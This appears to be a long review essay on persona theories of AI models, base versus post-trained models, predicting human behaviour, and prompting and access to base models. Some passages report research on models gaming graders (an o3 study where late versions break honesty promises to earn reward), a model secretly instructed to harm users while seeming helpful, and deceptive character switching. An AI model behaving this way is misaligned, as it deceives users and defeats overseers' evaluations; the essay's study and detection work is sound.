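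*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took versions of a model saved early in pretraining and extracted directions in their activity that correspond to character traits. Adding these directions to the post-trained model's activity still changed its behaviour in the expected way. The Assistant's traits therefore build on something the model learned in pretraining. But Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier for researchers to find than features new to post-training.

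Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. Claude completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Nothing in its post-training would have rewarded that goal, which is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The completion is good evidence that the model draws on such writing when it has to invent an AI's secret, but poor evidence that it has a secret goal, because the researchers supplied the premise that there was one.

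### Results that fit less well

Some behaviour doesn't resemble any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Strings of near-gibberish can also make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute both to a network that simulates the Assistant badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because any odd behaviour can be attributed to poor simulation.

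Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that an assistant is still a pure predictor. The researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a harmless dice problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability across 50 versions of the test.

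The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences had affected a prediction about something other than the Assistant. That would be a serious fault in a predictor, because if a user asked what would happen in an imagined laboratory, the answer might lean towards whatever the Assistant preferred. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character, that the network may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or that the network may have preferences of its own.

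### Could there be an agent behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of the system's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. At the other, it is what people in the field call a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off.

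An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate someone who lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. That character is telling the truth when it says it doesn't know, but the system as a whole still deceives the user, and a test that looks for a lying character could miss the deception.

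The case for the operating-system view is that post-training teaches fairly little, and that reusing a character is easier than building an agent from scratch. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. But agents don't have to come from characters, since networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels through reward alone. Marks and colleagues expect the argument that post-training teaches little to weaken as developers do more of it, although they hadn't noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when reward training grew a lot.

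### Critics of the theory

A commenter on the post argued that its theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not evil, so if the training had produced no malice, that could also have been counted as support for the theory. One of the authors replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples made files open to every user of the computer when nobody had asked for that. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss. The general complaint is still fair, because predictions made before an experiment would be much stronger evidence than explanations found afterwards.

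*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that it will stop being useful for safety as models become superintelligent. No pretraining text comes from a superintelligent AI, so a model that becomes one through reward training has to extrapolate what a superintelligent Claude would value. The values it arrives at will depend on the biases of the training process, which differ from those of human learning and reflection. The essay adds that some skills learned through reward training, such as producing several answers and choosing the best, have little to do with character.

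A reader replied that a model wouldn't suddenly notice it had become superintelligent and start over, and that the motives training had reinforced, good or bad, would mostly persist. This seems right about sudden changes, but it doesn't rule out slow drift. Another commenter expected heavy reward training to distort the Assistant gradually, until the distinction between the character and the network stopped making sense.

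### Models with heavy reward training

The most relevant evidence from 2026 is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long run of training that rewarded ability, with no safety training. They tested whether the model does what its developers want or what it believes the grader, the program that scores its answers, will reward. These are usually the same, so the researchers gave the model false beliefs that made the two differ.

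The experiment used two copies of each saved version of the model, trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to be honest.

| Saved version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
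|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. On 14 other programming tests, where the beliefs concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. The method had correctly identified which authority a model favored when the researchers had trained it to please a particular one. However, the researchers can't rule out that some difference between the sets of documents affected the results, and the findings apply only to programming tasks.

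This looks a lot like the agent on the simplicity route, which works out what earns reward and then does it. It shows that long reward training can make a model's beliefs about the grader decisive. It's also a reason to distrust good results on safety tests, since a model that tries to please graders will try to pass them. It doesn't prove that such an agent exists outside any persona, because a character could behave the same way, like a student who writes whatever the examiner wants to read. Nor does it show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

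Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting only partly prevents this kind of problem. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason why what a model learns under a special prompt sometimes spreads beyond it. They propose that a model's default persona, the one it adopts without special instructions, also influences all its other personas. They fine-tuned 120 versions of two small models, teaching each version one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 prompts. The habit tended to spread further when the prompt's persona was close to the default. In Qwen3-4B, the correlation between the persona's distance from the default and how well the habit stayed confined to its training prompt was 0.72.

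They then added a penalty for changing a chosen reference persona during reward training. Cheating fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains. This penalty worked much better than the ordinary one did against the weak judge, although the tasks were different. This suggests that what the penalty protects may matter more than its strength.

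### What each answer means for safety

If reward training only selects a condition, the methods of the 2023 proposal still apply. Developers have to ask which author a reward makes likely, just as users have to ask which author a prompt makes likely. This may be true even for developers who use RLHF hoping to get something other than a predictor because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, they would still have a conditioned predictor.

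The persona selection model leads to slightly different advice, which is to judge each training answer by what it implies about the person who would give it. For example, developers may want an assistant to keep its instructions private. Training it to say that it has no instructions would reinforce a dishonest persona. Developers can keep the instructions private and reinforce a discreet persona instead by training it to say that it can't share them.

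If the hypothesis fails and the model is an agent with its own aim, choosing the right condition no longer controls what it does. An agent given a prompt that implies the text comes from honest human researchers will infer what the user hopes to read, and will write that for as long as it serves its aim. A different date, an imagined disaster or a more reliable source in the prompt would change what the agent writes but not its aim. Developers would need a way to detect the aim, or they would have to use a base model and give up the abilities that reward training brings out.

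Real models may fall somewhere in between. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them when given no other instructions. A prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26%. The original model accepted none, with or without that prompt. The prompt had a large effect but didn't fully undo the training.

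## Psych-201: predicting people with base and post-trained models

The 2023 proposal needs a model that predicts people well. Psychology experiments can test this directly because they record what each participant did. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset of written transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants.

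Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, people press E if a compound word exists and R if it doesn't. One participant correctly accepts "bloodshed" and rejects "bunkpunk", but wrongly rejects "seaplane". To predict this person well, a model has to assign some probability to mistakes.

### How the scoring works

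A model reads the transcript up to each response and predicts that response. Its score is the log loss, summed over the tokens in each response and averaged over the responses of participants held back for testing. The best score, 1.557, came from the base model Qwen2.5-72B. A model that gave every actual response a probability of about 21% would get the same score. Some experiments ask for a freely chosen word, so even an ideal predictor would have a substantial loss.

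Binz and colleagues compared models across experiments using an effect size called Cohen's d. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual values vary. For example, if a base model's average loss is 0.60, its post-trained version's is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.70, d is 0.10. The researchers calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results.

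### What post-training costs

The main comparison covered the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Post-training made predictions of people worse by an average d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. The base version predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. These figures come from transcripts in plain text, and the instruction-tuned models did even worse when the transcripts were in their usual chat format.

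The gap has grown with newer models. For Qwen's instruction-tuned models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations.

By convention, even a d of 0.2 is small. An earlier study of similar data reported that a difference of 0.14 in log loss corresponded to a d of 0.20. At that rate, a d of 0.11 is a difference of about 0.08, so where a base model assigns a probability of 50% to a person's actual choice, the instruction-tuned version assigns about 46%. This conversion is rough because the earlier study pooled all responses instead of averaging over experiments. The difference hardly matters for a single choice, but over 100 responses, the instruction-tuned model's probability for the person's whole sequence of choices would be about 2,000 times lower than the base model's.

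One possible explanation is that post-trained models are overconfident. Overconfidence raises the log loss, as in the example of rain and snow, but it doesn't change which response a model gives the highest probability. If overconfidence were the whole problem, post-training would leave accuracy unchanged. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in experiments with a fixed set of choices, so post-training must also have changed which response some models gave the highest probability.

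The losses were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's shortcuts and biases in reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

### Centaur

Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201 with about 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. The training used log loss, as pretraining does, but only on the participants' responses. It kept the original weights fixed and trained new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

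On new participants in the same experiments, the average loss fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which is like raising the probability assigned to each actual choice from 56% to 64%. Centaur also beat specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. A test that matters more for careful conditioning had Centaur play whole sessions by itself, reading its own choices as it went. In one task, some people learn by planning ahead and others by repeating what worked, and Centaur's sessions showed a similar mixture.

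On tasks in Psych-201 that Centaur had not trained on, its predictions improved by an average d of 0.28, more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. The standard error was 0.10, so the exact size is uncertain. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) found that such gains don't always extend to new experiments. After the same kind of training, all fourteen of the smaller base models it tested beat a Qwen3-14B base model without that training on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new ones.

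Critics had suspected that Centaur mostly exploits patterns in a participant's earlier choices, such as a habit of pressing the same key. Oh and Gobet tested their own models by replacing the details of what participants saw and what feedback they received with placeholders. This removed about three quarters of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so the models were not relying on earlier choices alone.

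### Describing the person in the prompt

Psych-201 also tests whether conditioning a model on information about a participant improves its predictions of that person's responses. The researchers put a short interview before each transcript, in which the participant states details such as age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results.

The details made almost no difference. The effect ranged from a d of −0.02 (slightly worse predictions) to 0.02 (slightly better). By the same rough conversion, even the largest improvement raises a 50% probability to less than 51%. Base models gained as little as instruction-tuned ones. The result also held in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

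An ideal predictor might not gain much either. Suppose that knowing someone's age should change the probability of a choice from 50% to 55%. A predictor that made this adjustment would lower its average log loss by only 0.005, a d of about 0.01. The transcripts also contain everything the person did earlier in the session, which may already reveal whatever their age would suggest. So the result shows that these details add little to a record of someone's behaviour, but they could still be useful without one.

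Other studies have tried much longer descriptions, usually to build a "digital twin" that answers surveys as a particular person would. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with a person's full data were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for twins with only demographic details and 62.9% for random guessing. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports 76.5% accuracy with demographics alone and 75.7% with 500 of the person's own earlier answers. These accuracy figures can look respectable even if a model predicts the average person every time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that most models stayed close to such averages even when they had a person's writing or personality scores, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

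Interviews have worked better. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park and Bernstein, 2024) describes simulations of over 1,000 Americans based on two-hour spoken interviews. Participants also answered the test questions twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answer twice. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, its adjusted accuracy is 85% (68/80). According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), simulations based on the interviews had an adjusted accuracy of about 85%, compared with about 70% for those based on demographics alone. People may reveal more by talking for two hours than by answering hundreds of multiple-choice questions, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

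Training helps too. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Chiron, partly to predict answers withheld from people's records. It averaged 50.4% accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour, while leading general models scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. This suggests that personal records contain useful information that general models fail to capture.

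A model can also respond too strongly to a description. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of small open models with real surveys. The post-trained version always changed its answers more when the described person changed, but it could match real people less closely than the base version did. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this added mismatch, though the models still put some groups in the wrong order.

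This is a serious problem for the 2023 proposal to improve on real research by describing a researcher who always sleeps well and is always in a good mood. A model might ignore that description, or write a caricature of a cheerful researcher. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a few traits describe a large group of people, so each run may produce a different member of the group. They recommend giving a base model samples of the person's own dialogue instead. For careful conditioning, this suggests that starting the prompt with pages of a researcher's real work would probably work better than describing the researcher.

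### Producing answers and estimating them

Studies disagree about whether models can stand in for survey respondents, partly because they test different abilities. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "emulation", in which a model repeatedly answers as individual people, from "estimation", in which it states what percentage of people would choose each option. The study used 59 questions from an American survey on economic issues, asked about the whole population and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question, and another model sorted them into the survey's four options.

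The table shows the average error, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey. Predicting 25% for every option gives an error of 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

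The base models were much better at emulation, and the post-trained models were usually better at estimation. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, 0.142. Post-trained models can therefore estimate what people think fairly well without being able to answer as those people would.

The base models still did not emulate the survey very well. By this measure, their predictions were hardly closer to the survey results than a guess of four equal shares, though they did clearly better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses. The base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. At these ratios, a real gap of 20 points between two groups would become 14 points in the base models and 40 in the post-trained models.

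Careful conditioning depends mainly on emulation, because the user wants the text that the predicted researcher would write. Estimation could still help the user choose a prompt. They could ask a post-trained model how often people would achieve what the prompt describes, and then give the prompt to a base model.

### The loss of variety

In 2022, janus noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered the question "Are bugs real?" in nearly the same way every time, saying that there is no one answer. When janus rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, it often returned to the same closing sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and raising it to 1.9 produced nonsense. The base model, davinci, gave varied answers.

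janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned that OpenAI had probably not used it on this model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and that it had lost more variety than models trained with human feedback.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 more systematically with four post-trained versions of it. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Meta's own post-trained version answered 7 most of the time, while the base model's answers were much more evenly spread. People also favour 7, so the test measures randomness rather than resemblance to people.

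They also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and chose the best reply. Only an unpredictable player can do well against such an opponent. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
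| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Trained only to imitate example answers | −21 | 6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50 | −38 |

Here, the version trained only by imitation stayed closest to the base model, but text-davinci-002 lost a lot of variety from fine-tuning on chosen samples. The type of training alone doesn't seem to determine how much variety a model loses.

In a small poetry contest, human judges rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences tracked pleasantness more closely than originality, which may explain why training on preferences produces agreeable, similar poems. The same tendency would make predicted research less useful, because someone who samples a hundred imaginary researchers wants many different approaches to a problem, and a post-trained model may give the same one every time.

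### From experiments to expert work

Most of the evidence comes from members of the public making quick choices. Experts may be different, because they make fewer of the mistakes that post-trained models predict badly. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining, negotiation and other games with several rounds, the base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. The post-trained models predicted better on one-round textbook games, choices between lotteries, and even the first round of the longer games. They did well where people act roughly as theory recommends, but badly once people began reacting to each other.

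A finished proof or a textbook calculation is more like the one-round games, so a post-trained model might predict an expert's final answer at least as well as a base model. A year of research is more like the long games, because researchers respond to failed experiments and colleagues' objections, and they stick with some ideas longer than they should. This is only an analogy, but it favours base models for predicting the course of a project. A much better test would be to give both kinds of model the earlier pages of real laboratory notebooks and score how well they predict the later ones.

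A model that predicts experts less accurately may still write better research than they do, because reproducing their mistakes would not help the user. But the safety case for careful conditioning depends on the model writing what people would write. If post-training improves the research by moving the model away from human behaviour, that argument no longer applies, and the user has to judge the model as an AI author.

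## Prompting base models, and who can still get one

Base models seem the better choice for predicting how people work, but they are awkward to use because they continue the text of a request instead of responding to it. Suppose a researcher wants a referee's report on a draft paper, the critical review that a journal commissions before deciding whether to publish. She could paste the draft into an assistant and ask for one. A base model given the same draft and request will continue them as a document, perhaps a handout with more exercises for students. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write that a base model asked a question directly usually repeats it, invents further questions, adds background, or answers unhelpfully.

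### Building a prompt for a referee's report

She can start by replacing the request with a document for the model to continue. If she puts the draft first and the heading "Report of Referee 2" after it, the natural continuation is a report. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) similarly gives post-trained models direct test questions and base models statements to complete.

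The heading could still come from a parody or a student exercise, so she adds a source and a date, such as a journal's review file with a manuscript number. An early date makes an AI referee less likely, but a report dated 2019 on a paper that cites work from 2025 looks like a fake. She should therefore use the earliest date that fits the draft's references. Some journals publish reports only for papers they accepted, so naming one of them as the source makes a favourable report more likely, even if she doesn't intend that.

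Given only a heading, a base model may write two vague sentences, or it may finish the report and continue into the authors' reply. Worked examples help with both problems. A user can put two or three earlier papers in the prompt, each followed by a detailed report that ends with the same closing line, and have software stop the model when it writes that line. The example reports should reach different verdicts, because after three rejections the model will probably predict a fourth.

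Finally, she writes the opening words of the report herself, since many real reports begin with a polite summary and some never get much further. "The main error in this paper is" would be a bad choice. It implies that the referee found a serious error, so the model will describe one whether or not it exists. A neutral opening avoids this. After the examples, the prompt might end like this:

> Manuscript 2021-0417. Received 4 March 2021.
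>
> *(title and full text of the draft)*
>
> Report of Referee 2
>
> I checked the analyses in the order in which they appear. First,

Real referees sometimes say they reran an analysis, so the predicted referee may still claim this even though the model has run nothing. The researcher has to check every criticism against the paper.

### Prompts in place of training

Prompts like this one can also turn a base model into an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations, totalling 4,600 words, before each user's question. The assistant in every conversation was polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without trying to optimise them.

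The prompt improved the models' choices between better and worse answers. None of the conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, presumably because a considerate character would. People who tested the models slightly preferred the full prompt to one with a single conversation. On programming tests, the prompt made small models perform worse but helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

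Askell and colleagues also show how prompting differs from training on the same text. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while a model trained on that list learns that such lists are common but doesn't predict that a new document will begin with 64. To get the effect of a prompt without including it every time, they trained a model to make the same predictions it would have made with the prompt. Testers preferred the prompted model to this one about 53% of the time. The researchers expected prompting to have serious limits, partly because a model's answers may sound like an honest person's while falsely implying that it can book a flight.

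Lin and colleagues used a much shorter prompt, called URIAL, which fits some general instructions and three example answers into 1,011 tokens. They tested it on 1,000 requests and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score the answers from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, while its developer's post-trained version averaged 4.44. The smaller of two Llama 2 models did slightly worse with the prompt than after post-training, and the larger did slightly better.

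They also compared the models token by token. At 78% of positions, the token that a post-trained Llama 2 model produced was also the one the base model ranked most likely. Many of the differences were stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank". Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that post-training mostly teaches a style of answering, but acknowledged that mathematics, programming and agents might still need training. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal, as the experiment with substituted tokens on the AIME problems showed.

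Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used a test that scores an answer and a follow-up answer, each out of 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, post-trained | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
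| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The follow-up scores were low partly because URIAL's examples contain only one question each. Two-question examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

Much of URIAL's apparent success came from its sampling settings, a temperature of zero and a penalty for repeated words. With those settings and no prompt, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Removing the written instructions made little difference, but when Zhao and colleagues swapped the answers among six example questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. Adding more examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30. For the referee's report, this suggests spending effort on a few good example reports that discuss the papers they are paired with, rather than on a long description of an ideal referee.

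### Branching tools

A base model's samples vary a lot, so users often generate several and keep the best. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* describes Loom, a tool janus built for this, which generates a chosen number of continuations of a chosen length from a prompt for the user to sift through. Later tools such as *textile*, by deepfates, let the user branch from any point in the text, go back and compare paths. With a referee's report, the researcher could generate five versions of each paragraph and discard the vague ones. This also protects the rest of the report, since a careless paragraph left in the context makes the model more likely to continue as a careless referee would.

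Choosing among branches is a strong form of selection. A user who picks one of four continuations at ten successive points has chosen one of about a million paths. The result depends on her taste as well as on the model's predictions, and the model may have assigned it a very low probability. One critic's objection to rewriting prompts until the output looks good applies here too.

### Using a base model to detect hidden instructions

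A base model can also be useful without generating text. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used one to judge what instructions another model had received.

Amram secretly told the post-trained Olmo 3 7B model that it wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do after a cashier hands over too much change. Filters removed every answer that looked suspicious. Amram then used the Olmo base model to calculate the probability of each remaining answer, once after a header describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and once after a neutral header, and subtracted the logarithm of the second probability from the logarithm of the first. A difference of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as probable after the first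 header. A single answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the differences over 30 answers.

The accuracy measure is the chance that the method scores a set of answers from the secretly harmful model higher than a set from the ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the base model reached 0.94. GPT-4.1, asked directly which instructions lay behind the answers, scored 0.48, and the model that had written the answers scored 0.36. In another test, the hidden instruction was to love either owls or trains, and the model wrote only sequences of numbers. The base model scored 0.96 at telling the owl sequences from the train sequences, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4.1.

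The signal also carried over between model families. The Qwen2.5 base model scored 0.82 on Olmo's harmful and ordinary answers. The post-trained Qwen model scored only 0.61 when Amram used its probabilities the same way, even with the exact hidden instructions in its prompt. Amram suggests that base models from different developers resemble each other because they are trained on similar text, while post-training makes them less alike.

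These results are good evidence that a one-paragraph description of an author can affect a base model's predictions in detail, even though stated facts such as a coin's bias often have little effect. But an auditor needs to guess the intention first. A header that mentioned only "a hidden intention" also picked out the model that openly loved owls, so it mostly detected that the model had received some instruction. Given 30 answers and six possible instructions, the base model identified the right instruction 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The tests used only 7-billion-parameter models, and the intentions came from instructions rather than training. Training may hide intentions better.

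Amram also had to leave out any header describing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model gave every post-trained model's answers their highest probability under that description. A base model can evidently match text to an AI assistant when the prompt offers that possibility, but this is a weaker ability than inferring an AI author unprompted.

### How access to base models has changed

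OpenAI once sold access to several base models. According to its *Deprecations* page, it announced on 20 March 2023 that it would shut down code-davinci-002, which it classed as a base model, three days later. In an email to customers, which a user posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI cited the newer GPT-3.5 models' progress at programming. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* objected that scientists can't reproduce a result without the exact model behind it.

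According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. But researchers had to apply, and the company offered access only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI's page lists a second shutdown date for the model, 4 January 2024.

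In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that two new base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, would replace the original GPT-3 base models. The company had no plans to release further models through the interface that served them. It gave some researchers access to GPT-4's base model. Zhao and colleagues got access through a researcher programme. A forum post from November 2023, *Impressions from base GPT-4*, describes this access as "given very selectively for research purposes". In a reply to the post, janus gave some impressions but was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the model's outputs.

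OpenAI later scheduled davinci-002 and babbage-002 to be shut down on 28 September 2026, citing declining usage. By November, OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, so it has probably shut them down.

Developers who publish a model's weights can't withdraw it in this way, because users keep their copies. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 with a base version at its largest size, 405 billion parameters. Running it at its usual precision takes about 810 gigabytes of memory, or at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips. That is beyond most individuals but feasible for a university. Olmo 3, Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, all from 2025, also have downloadable base versions.

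Other releases leave out the base model. Binz and colleagues note that Alibaba's latest Qwen generations have no base models at the larger sizes, which may be why the older Qwen2.5-72B was still their best predictor of people. In 2025, OpenAI published only the post-trained weights of its gpt-oss models. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes how Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, reworked the smaller model to behave like a base model again. Outsiders can't check how closely its probabilities match those of OpenAI's original base model.

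### Base models that have seen too much

A recent model called "base" can still be a poor predictor of human authors. Developers now often end pretraining on instructions and worked solutions, as the Olmo team did, and on test questions. This makes the model easier to prompt, but also more likely to continue almost any text with an assistant's answer.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes an open experiment in which the developers took a French and English base model and trained it on 400 billion tokens that included practice questions for standard tests, then on 100 billion more that included the test questions themselves. The model then scored about as well as leading models, but the developers suspected that this training had made its ordinary writing worse. A high score is therefore a poor reason to choose a base model for prediction.

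AI-written text is harder to avoid. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) calls davinci-002 relatively "clean" because newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on other models' outputs. The training data for davinci-002 ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Some developers add AI-written text to training data on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies how to have language models rewrite web pages as tutorials and other structured documents for pretraining. One set-up produced more than 10 million documents. At worst, only 0.057% of the documents shared a run of ten words with a test question, so the method leaks few answers. But an AI wrote all of these documents, which is a problem for a model meant to predict people. A model trained on enough of them may continue the referee's report with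 an assistant's bulleted list and cheerful summary. An early date and examples of human writing in the prompt should make this less likely, but they can't remove what the model has learned.

### Reasons to withhold base models, and reasons to want them

Companies worry about misuse because a base model hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama 2 base model scored 1.50 out of 5 for safety with a bare template and 4.96 with the URIAL prompt, which anyone can leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic say restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Competition is probably another reason for restricting access, since a rival with the base weights could skip the most expensive stage of training and build its own assistant.

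Demand for base models is also low. OpenAI's page for *davinci-002* advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. But competition is mainly a reason not to publish weights. A company could let approved researchers query a base model on its servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Restricting access this way would also limit misuse.

Researchers want access to base models so they can predict human behavior, audit other models as Amram did, and measure what post-training changes. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, based on interviews and a review of published papers, found that access strongly influences which projects researchers choose. OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT accounts to academics doesn't meet this need because it includes neither weights nor training data.

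The companies still use base models internally. Marks and colleagues published a short story continued by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they compared that model with the finished assistant in their coin-flip experiment. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat that comparison unless the company gives them access to the base model.
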